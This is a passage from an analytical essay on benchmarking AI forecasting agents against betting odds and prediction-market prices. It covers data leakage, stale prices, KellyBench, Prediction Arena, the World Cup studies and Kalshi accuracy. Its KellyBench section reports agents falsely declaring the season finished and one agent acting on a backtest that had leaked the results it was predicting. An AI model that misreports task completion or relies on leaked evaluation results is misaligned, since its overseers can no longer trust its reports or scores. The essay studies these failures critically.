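Even the second comparison is not completely fair. By August 2025, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved, so their price at the cutoff was their final price. The whole difference between 0.132 and 0.098 therefore came from the other 52 questions, on which the final price was better than the August price by about 0.14 on average. Sonnet may also have learned the answers to the 156 resolved questions in training. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 70% of those questions, but for only 44% of the other 52. A fair test would use only questions still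 open at the model's cutoff.

Some markets had no price at the cutoff because nobody had traded yet. For these, Douven used the starting price, which is 50% unless the market's creator changes it. They made up about 26% of the markets for the four models with the earliest cutoffs. A default of 50% is not a forecast by traders, and a creator who opened the market after the cutoff may have known later news. Douven repeated the comparison without these markets, and every model still did worse than the market price.

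If an agent can search for recent news, the right price for comparison is the one at the time of its last search, not at its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues stopped all searches at 00:00 on July 1 and used Polymarket prices from about a minute earlier.

In football, comparing a model with the closing odds is fair only if the model has the latest team news. KellyBench used closing odds but did not give the agents the line-ups for the coming match, which may already have been public. Some of the agents' disadvantage may therefore have come from missing information rather than poor modelling. The developer could supply the line-ups or compare the forecast with odds from before the teams announced them.

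### Old prices with new timestamps

A recorded price can be older than its timestamp. If a contract last traded on Monday, a program that records the latest price on Thursday will save Monday's price with Thursday's date. This is most likely in markets with little trading. Half of the questions that Wang and colleagues took from Polymarket had total trading of about $10,400 or less, and one had only $732. The developer should record the time of the last trade and the current offers to buy and sell, and leave out markets where the last trade is old or the offers are far apart.

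Averages across bookmakers can hide the same problem. Suppose an injury cuts a team's chance from 50% to 42%, but only six of ten bookmakers have updated their odds. The average probability is 45.2%. A model that forecasts 42% has an expected gain of 0.001 over this average, although it has no information that those six bookmakers lack. The median is 42%, but it would be 50% if only four bookmakers had reacted. Using one fast bookmaker, or discarding odds that have not changed since the news, avoids both errors.

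Even a well-known archive may give only approximate times for its odds. Buchdahl's football archive has "pre-closing" odds as well as closing odds. According to its notes, quoted in *A view from the Pinnacle*, the pre-closing odds are from Friday afternoon for weekend games and Tuesday afternoon for midweek games, but the files do not give exact times. A model that uses Saturday morning's news therefore has most of a day's advantage over the pre-closing odds. For a Monday match, later news could extend that advantage to three days.

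The archive has the best closing odds across bookmakers only from the 2019/20 season. A developer who uses pre-closing odds for earlier seasons and closing odds afterwards compares the agent with a better-informed market in the later seasons, so the agent's gain might fall in 2019 even if its forecasts are as good as before.

### Prices after a goal

Timing errors are most dangerous while a match is in progress. Suppose a goal raises a team's chance of winning from 30% to 75%. If the model's data includes the goal but the recorded price is from a few seconds before it, the model has an expected gain of 0.45² = 0.20 on that forecast. If this happens in only one of every hundred forecasts, it adds 0.002 to the average gain.

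A market price can still be wrong a few seconds after news arrives. The economists Giovanni Angelini, Luca De Angelis and Carl Singleton studied prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, around the first goal of football matches. A goal is useful because everyone can see exactly when the news arrived. A University of Reading summary of their research reports errors in prices both before and during matches, with favourites too expensive, the opposite of the usual bias. The errors tended to grow after surprising goals. When an outsider scored late in a match, for example, traders still underestimated its chance of winning.

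These results concern how far prices moved, not how quickly. They suggest that a model could beat the price after a surprise goal by correcting a known bias, even if its clock matched the market's exactly. Prices from before kickoff give developers a more reliable yardstick, because small differences in timing rarely matter as much then.

### Live forecasts and the wait for results

When an agent forecasts events that have not happened yet, it cannot remember the results, find them on updated web pages or infer them from the questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only questions with no known answer when the forecasts come in. According to Epoch AI, the system now collects new questions and results every night.

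A live test also needs proof that nobody changed the forecasts afterwards. Foresight Arena's fingerprints provide this proof, because changing a single digit of a forecast would produce a different fingerprint. The agent has to add some long random text to the forecast before calculating the fingerprint. Without that text, anyone could discover a forecast in whole percentages by calculating the fingerprint for each of the 101 possible values and seeing which one matches.

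Sealing alone does not make the comparison fair. An agent could seal ten different sets of forecasts and reveal only the best, so the organiser has to count every set. The organiser should also record market prices at the moment of sealing. If an agent seals its forecasts at nine in the morning and the organiser records prices at noon, those prices can reflect three more hours of news.

The main drawback of waiting for new matches is the time it takes. If an agent tried 200 edits and waited for one weekend of league football after each, the process would take more than five years, since a season has about 38 rounds of matches. One weekend's matches are also too few to judge a small edit. Testing all 200 versions on the same weekends would be faster, but later edits could not build on the results of earlier ones. Closing line value gives an earlier signal, though it measures agreement with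 later prices, not with match results.

A mixed scheme uses past events for the search and live events for occasional checks.

| Method | Time to a score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Minutes or hours | The agent remembers or finds the results |
| Sealed live forecasts | Days to months | Too few results to guide the search |
| Backtests with live checks | Hours, then weeks for each check | Live results become part of the search if the developer keeps reusing them |

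FutureSearch works this way, and the same scheme suits an agent that builds football models. The agent can edit its model every night and test it on old matches. Every couple of months, the developer freezes the current version, seals its forecasts for the coming weeks and compares them with market prices from the same moment. *FutureSim (2026)* offers a faster intermediate test for agents that follow the news. It replays the first three months of 2026 day by day, and the agents can read only articles published up to the simulated date. The test is valid only for language models that finished training before the replayed period begins.

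Live checks can expose a serious leak long before they can confirm a small advantage. Suppose a model's forecasts typically differ from the price by ten percentage points on events with roughly even chances. The model beats the market by 0.01 in a backtest, but would trail it by 0.005 without leaked information. Telling these two possibilities apart takes about 275 matches, or six weekends in Europe's five biggest leagues. Confirming a real three-point advantage over the price would take 6,900 matches.

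## How AI agents have done against market prices

In most tests of AI against market prices, an agent either estimates a probability or trades with money it is given. KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues published in April 2026, comes closest to testing the proposal because its agents have to build their own football models.

### Building models in KellyBench

Each run covers the 120 matchdays of the 2023/24 Premier League season. The agent starts with £220 and a small computer without internet access. It has match results from 1993 onwards, bookmakers' odds from 2002 and player statistics from 2008. On each matchday it sees the closing odds and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and new player statistics, which it can use to retrain its model. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.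 A run takes 500 to 1,000 actions, such as running a program or placing a bet, and costs about $2,000 with GPT-5.4.

Grady and colleagues tested five language models, with five runs each.

| Language model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average bets | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
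| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything.

The returns alone would be weak evidence of bad forecasting. With a margin of 5.3%, a bettor whose probabilities match the market's loses an average of 5% of each stake. Over 115 bets, each 2% of the starting bankroll, that adds up to a loss of about 12% of the bankroll, which is more than GPT-5.4 lost on average. Closing line value adds no evidence, because the agents bet at the closing odds, which makes it zero for every bet.

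The last column is more useful because it is the gain over the market with the sign reversed. All five language models built forecasting models that did worse than the odds. But the figures cover only the bets that the agents placed, which is where a model is most likely to be wrong, so the gap over all matches was probably smaller. If a model's probabilities typically differ from the odds by ten percentage points, luck moves the average difference in log loss over 115 bets by about 0.019. The results for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are therefore only mild evidence that their forecasting models were worse than the market, especially as all five runs used the same season. The gaps for the other three language models are hard to explain by luck.

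One GPT-5.4 agent itself compared its model with the closing odds. The model's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the odds' 0.971, so the agent concluded that it had no advantage and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. A developer would want every agent to use the market price this way.

Harder tests than these odds were available. The odds came from Bet365 where possible, and otherwise from Gamebookers or Interwetten, whose odds had the most longshot bias of the five bookmakers that Goto and colleagues compared. Grady and colleagues plan to use betting-exchange odds in a later version.

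### What went wrong with the models

In the first match of the season, newly promoted Burnley hosted the champions, Manchester City. The odds on a Burnley win were 8.00, which implies a chance of at most 12.5%. A model built by one Opus 4.6 agent gave Burnley a 40.1% chance. The agent bet £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals, and lost all three bets.

A gap of almost 28 points between a model and the closing odds on such a well-known match nearly always means that the model is wrong. After losing the money, the agent found that its model depended too heavily on how often home teams win, and replaced it with one that blended a forecast of goals with the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll fell to £135 but ended the season at about £219.

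Promoted clubs caused trouble in most runs because the agents had little recent top-level data on them, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general way of dealing with this. The data contained no Premier League matches for Luton. A GLM-5 agent noticed the problem and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, who had also been promoted. A Kimi K2.5 agent used each club's whole record since 1993 and calculated an expected profit of 233% on a bet on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league.

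Many of the agents' backtests showed a profit that disappeared once the season began. In one Opus 4.6 run, the backtest reported a return of 9,858% because a step that adjusts the model's probabilities had already used the results it was supposed to predict. No valid model earns close to that against closing odds, so the agent should have stopped immediately. Instead, it used the model with small stakes and made 21.5%, the best result of any Opus run. When Grady and colleagues resampled the daily results of the Opus runs to simulate 50,000 seasons, about a third were profitable, so one good season is poor evidence that an agent built a good model.

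The agents could also have learned more during the season. Grady and colleagues write that most runs fitted a model once and never updated it, although their table of failures counts only seven such runs. Runs that adapted fully lost an average of 11.1%, those that adapted partly 49.6%, and those that did not adapt 70.0%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of retraining, because several of the fully adaptive runs used GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, which did better overall. Among the five Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the one that retrained its model made 33.7% and the other four lost an average of 91%, but a single successful run could easily have been lucky.

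Some losses had nothing to do with forecasting. One Kimi agent wrote a correct program for choosing stakes but never ran it, and later bet 98% of its bankroll on Burnley against Luton because of a garbled command. Another Kimi agent declared 39 times that the season was over while matches were still being played.

Similar problems dominated the headlines about an earlier version of KellyBench, which ran eight language models three times each. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) singled out xAI's Grok in its title. Two of the three Grok 4.20 runs got stuck in loops and declared the task finished during the season, and the third went bankrupt. Another model, Arcee Trinity, never placed a bet in two of its three runs. Grady and colleagues left both models out of the later version because neither could reliably complete a season. Their results show how well the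 two models could operate the simulation, but are little evidence of whether they could forecast football.

### Whether better methods would have helped

The agents might have lost because nobody could beat these odds with the data provided. To check, Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at quantitative betting funds to write a marking scheme for the agents' methods, with 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. For example, an agent gets up to two points for tracking how teams' strength changes over time, and one for taking into account how many ideas it has tried, because the best of 200 worthless models can look good by chance.

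Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 22.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.8%. About 8% of runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs with five points or fewer. Part of that difference arises because the scheme awards points for careful staking, which prevents bankruptcy regardless of how good the forecasts are.

Grady and colleagues then tried to improve Opus 4.6's results, testing each change in three runs. Giving the agent more than 30 research papers did not help, and neither did running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding tool. Giving it the marking scheme raised its score from 29.5% to 55.0%, and its average loss was only 0.7%. Three runs on one season cannot establish how large the improvement was, but the agent could evidently carry out better methods than the ones it chose for itself.

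Two people also had a week each to try the task. One, who had two years' experience of building football models, designed about 260 inputs, kept fewer than ten, and made 5.1% from 39 bets. That person's own model put the chance of losing money on those bets at 38%, so the profit may have been luck. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. The Dixon-Coles model, a standard statistical model from 1997, lost 15.4%, which was worse than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 but better than the other three language models.

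### Trading with real money

A trading agent chooses its own bets and can close them early, so its profit depends on much more than its forecasts. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six language models traded on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, starting with $10,000 each. From February 9 they also traded on Polymarket with real money.

| Language model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
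|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

The agents lost an average of 24% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. They had less opportunity to lose money on Polymarket, where they traded for half as long and made 481 trades, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi, so the smaller loss does not mean that Polymarket's prices were easier to beat. They could also search all of Polymarket, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of markets. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of settled Kalshi positions were on the weather, so the Kalshi results are mostly evidence about betting on temperature and snowfall.

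Trading costs explain some of the losses. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices was often two to five cents. An agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4% even if the event's probability hasn't changed. The agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the result, so they often paid this cost.

A high win rate didn't make the agents profitable. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket and still lost money. A trader who buys contracts at 80 cents has to win 80% of the time to break even.

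Zhang and colleagues did not score the agents' probabilities against the prices, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from bad forecasts. Wang and colleagues report in *Beyond Forecasting* that on an earlier benchmark, Prophet Arena, leading language models matched the market's probabilities but still did not break even when they bet.

*Prediction Arena* also includes four newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their returns on Polymarket ranged from −10.1% to +6.0%, but they traded with simulated money for only three days, which is too little evidence to rank them.

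### Forecasting the 2026 World Cup

An agent that states a probability for every match is easier to compare with the odds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI assistants to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each kickoff, the assistants searched the web and gave probabilities for the three possible results after 90 minutes, and they could stake up to $100 of imaginary money.

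| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |
| Bookmaker's odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |

Ding and colleagues conclude that no agent beat the market. That is true by Brier score, but Grok and Claude were both slightly ahead by log loss. Neither result means much. If an agent's probability for one team typically differs from the odds by five percentage points, luck moves the average difference in Brier score over 104 matches by about 0.007, which is several times the gap between the market and the best two agents.

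The differences were so small that the choice of matches would have decided whether each agent beat the odds. Claude, Grok and GPT-5.5 had better Brier scores than the odds in the 32 knockout matches, and Gemini did in the 72 group matches.

The close scores are also weak evidence of skill, because the agents could read the odds online, and an agent that rounded and repeated them would have had similar results. Claude mentioned betting markets in every forecast and GPT-5.5 in 92% of them. Gemini mentioned them in 12% and had the worst Brier score. All four agents picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

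The odds were opening prices, mostly from one bookmaker. The timing favoured the agents, because they could have read later news and prices. Closing odds, or an average across bookmakers, would have been a harder test.

In the betting results, profit depended little on small differences in accuracy. Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier scores, but Claude lost 18.1% of the money it staked and Grok made 10.3%. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, in a tournament where favourites won slightly more often than the odds implied. A bettor with no forecasting skill could have earned nearly the same return as Grok, 10.0%, by staking $100 on the favourite in every match.

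A second test on the same tournament was more favorable to AI. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems by the share of results they predicted correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 with web search got 70.7% right, against 68.3% for the bookmaker BetVictor and 65.4% for Polymarket. The lead over BetVictor amounts to two or three matches in a tournament of this length, and the comparison did not use exactly the same matches or prices from the same time. Counting correct picks also ignores probabilities, so a forecaster who gives the winner 40% gets the same credit as one who gives it 90%.

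### Training an agent on market questions

The systems tested so far were general-purpose language models. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model specifically to forecast, using 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that scored well. The reward for each forecast was 1 minus its Brier score. The model could search for news from before each question's forecast date but could not see the market price, which served as a yardstick rather than a training target.

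The trained model, a version of Qwen3.5-35B, scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools, and the other three leading models in the comparison did worse. Afifi and colleagues present this as a small model overtaking the best ones at about 5% of Opus's cost. But every model in the comparison did worse than the market, which scored 0.189, and worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. A ranking of only the AI models would not show this.

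The market's lead of 0.065 is far too large to be luck. Some of it may come from traders having more information rather than better judgement, because the agents could make only three searches per question and traders had no limit. On 104 questions that the market priced between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274 and the market scored 0.232.

After training, the model answered nearly every question instead of 79% of them, its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely, and it searched less, which is not always an improvement. When asked on June 11, 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month, the trained model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, found an article from August 2024, and answered 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04 even though its evidence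 was almost two years old.

When the researchers gave the models the market price, the scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215. The best score beat the market's by 0.003, which Afifi and colleagues rightly do not treat as a reliable win.

Training for accuracy can also make an agent a worse trader. *Beyond Forecasting* describes an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training improved an agent's predictions of market movements, but the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

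### Newer models on Polymarket questions

The most recent results come from FABench, an October 2026 backtest in which Wang and colleagues ask agents to forecast events as of July 1, 2026. Its language models include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all released in September 2026. Of its 287 questions, 54 also had a Polymarket price to compare with the forecasts.

Without search tools, all eight models did worse than the market on these 54 questions. With search tools, six came close, and the best three did slightly better than the market. The tools blocked prediction-market sites, so these agents could not copy the price as the World Cup agents could. Their results are therefore much better evidence of forecasting ability than agreement with odds an agent has just read.

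FABench reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and its best model scored 2.7 points above the market. If the market's Brier score was about 0.18, the model improved on it by about 0.022. On 54 questions with even odds, where the model and the price typically differ by 15 percentage points, luck moves the average gain by about 0.020. A worthless model could easily do this well, and with eight models tested, the best one is likely to have been lucky. By the standard used for the earlier sample sizes, 54 questions could confirm a perfectly accurate model's advantage only if its forecasts typically differed from the price by 34 percentage points.

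The market was also a weaker benchmark than it could have been. Of the 54 questions, 33 came directly from Polymarket, many of them from markets with little trading. AI agents wrote the other 21, which Wang and colleagues matched to similar Polymarket contracts, but only two of those contracts had exactly the same rules. For the other 19, the price was a forecast of a slightly different question. All 54 forecasts also have the same date, so one economic surprise could affect several answers.

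The results therefore support rough equality with thinly traded markets, but do not show that any model beats them. Even rough equality is a change from early 2026, when the best agents in KellyBench were still losing to closing odds and misusing their own tools. Comparing the two benchmarks can't measure how much agents have improved, because the tasks are too different. A FABench agent reads the news and states a probability, while a KellyBench agent must write a program to forecast hundreds of matches. GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might build a much better football model than GPT-5.4 did.

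Testing this on the 2023/24 season would be risky, because a more capable agent could make better use of results it remembers. A live season would avoid that problem, but 380 matches is a small sample. Even a perfectly accurate model would typically have to differ from the odds by about 13 percentage points for the test to confirm an advantage over them. Testing whether the model adds anything to the odds would require a gap of about six points.

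## Market prices outside sport

The fourth premise is that enough prices exist, soon enough, on the questions of interest. This is easily true of football. The big leagues play thousands of similar matches a year, so luck averages out. Many informed people bet on each match, so a badly wrong price rarely lasts. Everyone knows the result the same day, hardly anyone disputes it, and the forecaster can't change it. Prices on other subjects are useful to the extent that those subjects share these features.

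Most trading on prediction markets is on sport too. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) estimates that sport accounts for about 90% of the volume on Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% on Polymarket. Its author, who runs FutureSearch, sorted about 194,000 markets, most of them from January 2024 to March 2026. Only 6,797 were on questions whose answers might be useful to anyone besides bettors, and 5,703 of those had resolved. If the resolved questions were independent and had even odds, they would be enough to confirm an advantage of about 3.3 percentage points over the market price. But many of them depend on the same few events, and a model built for one subject can use only a small share of them.

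### How accurate Kalshi's prices are

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied prices on Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that were open for at least 24 hours, had at least $1,000 of trading, and ended with a gap of no more than 20 cents between the offers to buy and sell. This left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract, they took the last price before closing and, where possible, the price at the same time on each of the ten days before. Counting the "yes" and "no" sides separately, they had 313,972 prices.

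The prices predicted results fairly well, and their average error fell each day as closing approached. The error was the average distance between the price and the result, which would be a bad score for an agent because it isn't proper. An agent that believes an event is 60% likely expects an error of 0.48 if it reports 60% but only 0.40 if it reports 100%.

Kalshi also had a favourite-longshot bias. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The bias is a serious problem for buyers of cheap contracts but a smaller one for developers who use prices as a yardstick. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% on average, but the two-percentage-point error adds only 0.0004 to the market's expected Brier score. It adds about 0.005 to the expected log loss, so a developer who uses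 log loss has more reason to correct the bias.

About two thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90, which leaves a model little room to improve on them. Trading was also thin, with a median of $8,982 per contract from both sides together and $35 per transaction. Even so, the bias was about as strong in the busiest markets as in most of the others. Asterisk found that markets with higher volume were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. Requiring a minimum trading volume therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate price.

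### Makers and takers

Kalshi's customers trade with one another. Makers post offers, and takers accept them. On May 7, 2025, takers could pay 32 cents for a "yes" contract, which would win if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. They could also pay 72 cents for the opposite "no" contract, which amounts to selling "yes" at 28 cents. The last recorded trade was at 28 cents. If the last taker had bought "yes" instead, the recorded price would have been 32 cents, even with no new information about inflation. The midpoint of the two offers, 30 cents, doesn't depend on which side the last taker chose.

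Takers lost an average of 31% per contract after fees, and makers lost 12%. These averages weight contracts equally rather than by dollars, so the many cheap contracts make the losses larger. Bürgi and colleagues explain the difference between takers and makers with a simple model. A maker who knows that an event has a 90% chance and wants a 4% return will pay about 86 cents for "yes". The taker on the other side then pays 14 cents for a 10% chance and loses about 30% on average. Makers also lose money on cheap contracts, which Bürgi and colleagues attribute to slight overconfidence. A maker who thinks a 2% chance is 2.5%, and pays 2.5 cents for it, loses 20% on average.

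The gap between offers can also keep a market small. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025) explains how, using a model of betting exchanges. If few people accept offers, those who post them demand better prices for themselves to make waiting worthwhile, which deters more people from accepting. Two markets on similar questions can therefore end up with very different gaps, so a developer has to check the actual offers on each one.

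### Whether a price is an average belief

Manski (2006) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that a prediction-market price can be far from the crowd's average opinion, even though people often describe it as that average. In the simplest version of his argument, every trader has the same amount of money and bets all of it on whichever side looks underpriced.

If the price of "yes" is p, each "yes" contract costs p and the matching "no" contract costs 1 − p, so a share p of all the money must be on "yes". This means that a share p of the traders think the chance is above p, and the rest think it is below. The average belief is lowest if the first group's beliefs are barely above p and the second group's are all zero, which gives p × p. It is highest if the first group is certain of "yes" and the second group's beliefs are barely below p:

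p² ≤ average belief ≤ 2p − p²

At a price of 60 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

Few people bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that under a broad range of more realistic assumptions, prices are usually close to the average belief. The match is exact in one well-known case, where traders choose their stakes with Kelly's formula. A trader with wealth w and belief q then buys this many "yes" contracts, with a negative number meaning "no" contracts:

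w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

Purchases on the two sides balance only when p equals the average of all the beliefs, weighted by wealth.

A developer can test whether market prices predict events well by comparing past prices with results, without settling this debate. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) points out that the case for these markets was always that prices predict events well, and Manski did not dispute that.

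### Elections

Elections attract far more money to prediction markets than most subjects do, but they are rare, and the contracts on a single election tend to win or lose together. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared three statistical models with Polymarket on the US elections of November 2024, covering the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. No model beat the market on the presidency, but some clearly beat it on less prominent races, which fits the idea that prices are less accurate where fewer people trade.

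These 41 contracts provide much less evidence than 41 football matches. If a model's gains on any two contracts had a correlation of 0.3, all 41 would provide about as much evidence as three independent events. Andrew Gelman (2025), a statistician who worked on one of the models, called the election a sample of size one in a blog post about the paper. He also thought that a different choice in building his team's model would have improved its result.

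Sethi and colleagues scored the models by the profit of an imaginary trader who believed their forecasts. They objected to averaging daily Brier scores because a flaw can improve a model's score in a single election. Suppose a model's forecast for a candidate always jumps after a party convention and then falls back. If the candidate wins, the jump improves the model's average score, although over many elections the Brier score would penalise such unjustified jumps. A trader who followed the model would have bought after the jump and sold after the fall, which earns nothing unless the market price rose in between.

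The result of one election also says little about which of two forecasts was better. Before the 2024 vote, several forecasters gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance and Polymarket gave him about 60%. *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* starts from a 90% belief that the first group was right. After Trump's victory, that belief should fall only to:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 88%

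Analyses disagree about whether markets or models forecast better close to an election, as one would expect from so few elections. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2020 a prediction market did better than a statistical model months before the vote, but the model did better as the vote approached. A simple average of the two beat both overall. In the 2026 midterms, markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near Election Day, when the polls were out of date, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026).

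The choice of platform also matters. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and report that 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket predicted the outcome better than chance. These figures do not rank the platforms fairly, because Kalshi and especially Polymarket had more markets on odd details, such as a candidate's exact winning margin (Good Authority, *The perils of election prediction markets*, 2025). After Clinton and Huang allowed for this, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly, though PredictIt was still more accurate. The percentages also depend on how uncertain the questions were. If every favourite on a platform had a price of 67 cents and the prices were perfect, the favourites would win 67% of the time.

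Prices for the same contract also differed between platforms, so a program that copied one platform's price could seem to beat another's. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump win and a Harris win did not add up to $1. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) estimated that nearly 85% of lasting price changes across nine betting platforms during the same election began on Polymarket or Betfair. Prices on those two platforms would have been the hardest to beat in that election by copying news from elsewhere.

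### Economic releases

Governments publish inflation and unemployment figures on fixed dates, so contracts on them resolve quickly and almost without dispute. Contracts with different thresholds can also be combined to give probabilities for a range of outcomes. In July 2025, a Kalshi contract that would pay $1 if US interest rates were above 4% after December's central bank meeting cost 40 cents, and one for rates above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance of a rate above 4% but no higher than 4.25%.

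*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared such prices with Bloomberg's survey of economists. The table shows the average error on the day of release since 2022, in percentage points.

| Release | Bloomberg survey | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

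Kalshi did better than the survey on headline inflation, but the evidence is modest. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons between the two, using three releases, three ways of reading Kalshi's prices and two measures of error. Three comparisons favoured Kalshi at the 10% significance level, but chance alone would produce about two significant differences.

On the day before each central bank meeting, the average interest rate calculated from Kalshi's prices was as accurate as the rate given by interest-rate futures, with both off by an average of 0.01 points. The outcome that Kalshi's prices made most likely was always correct, but comparing that record with the futures' error favours Kalshi, because futures give an average rate, which will be slightly off even when one outcome is nearly certain. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference between that record and the futures' error to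 a single meeting in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly favoured a cut of half a point over a quarter.

Kalshi's prices may also include payment for risk. People who fear inflation may pay extra for a contract that pays out when inflation is high, much as they do for insurance. Diercks and colleagues found some evidence that prices overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment, but overall the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

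The main problem is that there are too few releases. With one even-odds question per monthly inflation report, confirming a ten-point advantage over the price would take about 620 reports, or 52 years. Adding more contracts on the same report hardly helps, because one number settles all of them. A developer could combine statistics from many countries, but a surprise such as a jump in oil prices would affect many of them at once.

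### Weather, replication and AI progress

Daily temperature is the most like football of these subjects. Kalshi runs markets on the next day's highest temperature in several cities, and they settle within about a day. These markets can attract steady trading. *PredictionMarketBench*, for example, includes six contracts on New York's high for January 20, 2026, with 8,044 trades between them. A developer with one even-odds question per day in each of 20 cities would have 7,300 questions a year. If the questions were independent, confirming a five-point advantage would take about four months. In practice it would take longer, because one warm front can affect several cities for days.

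As with flu, good public forecasts are available, so the developer should require the model to beat both those forecasts and the market price. The prices also have to come from before the day begins, because the day's high temperature may already be on record by late afternoon. The forecaster can't change the weather, but someone might tamper with the thermometer reading, as is suspected to have happened at the Paris airport.

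Markets on slower-moving risks have had much less success. In 2021 Kalshi launched weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, which averaged only $8,000 of trading each, according to Asterisk. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, and they did. One miss proves little, since 3% events happen, but with so little money at stake, few people had a reason to look for mistakes in the price.

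In replication markets, traders bet on whether a published result will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Forecasting this is close to the work that people want research agents to do, but the supply of questions is a serious problem because someone has to fund and run each repeat study, which can take months or years. A project that repeats 40 studies could confirm that a perfectly accurate model beats the market price only if the model's forecasts typically differed from the price by 39 percentage points. Testing whether the model adds any information to the price would still require a gap of about 20 points.

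The organisers also have to define success in advance, because a repeat study might find an effect in the same direction but half as large, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that confirms the original. The forecaster must have no part in the repeat study, since choices about its design or analysis could change the result.

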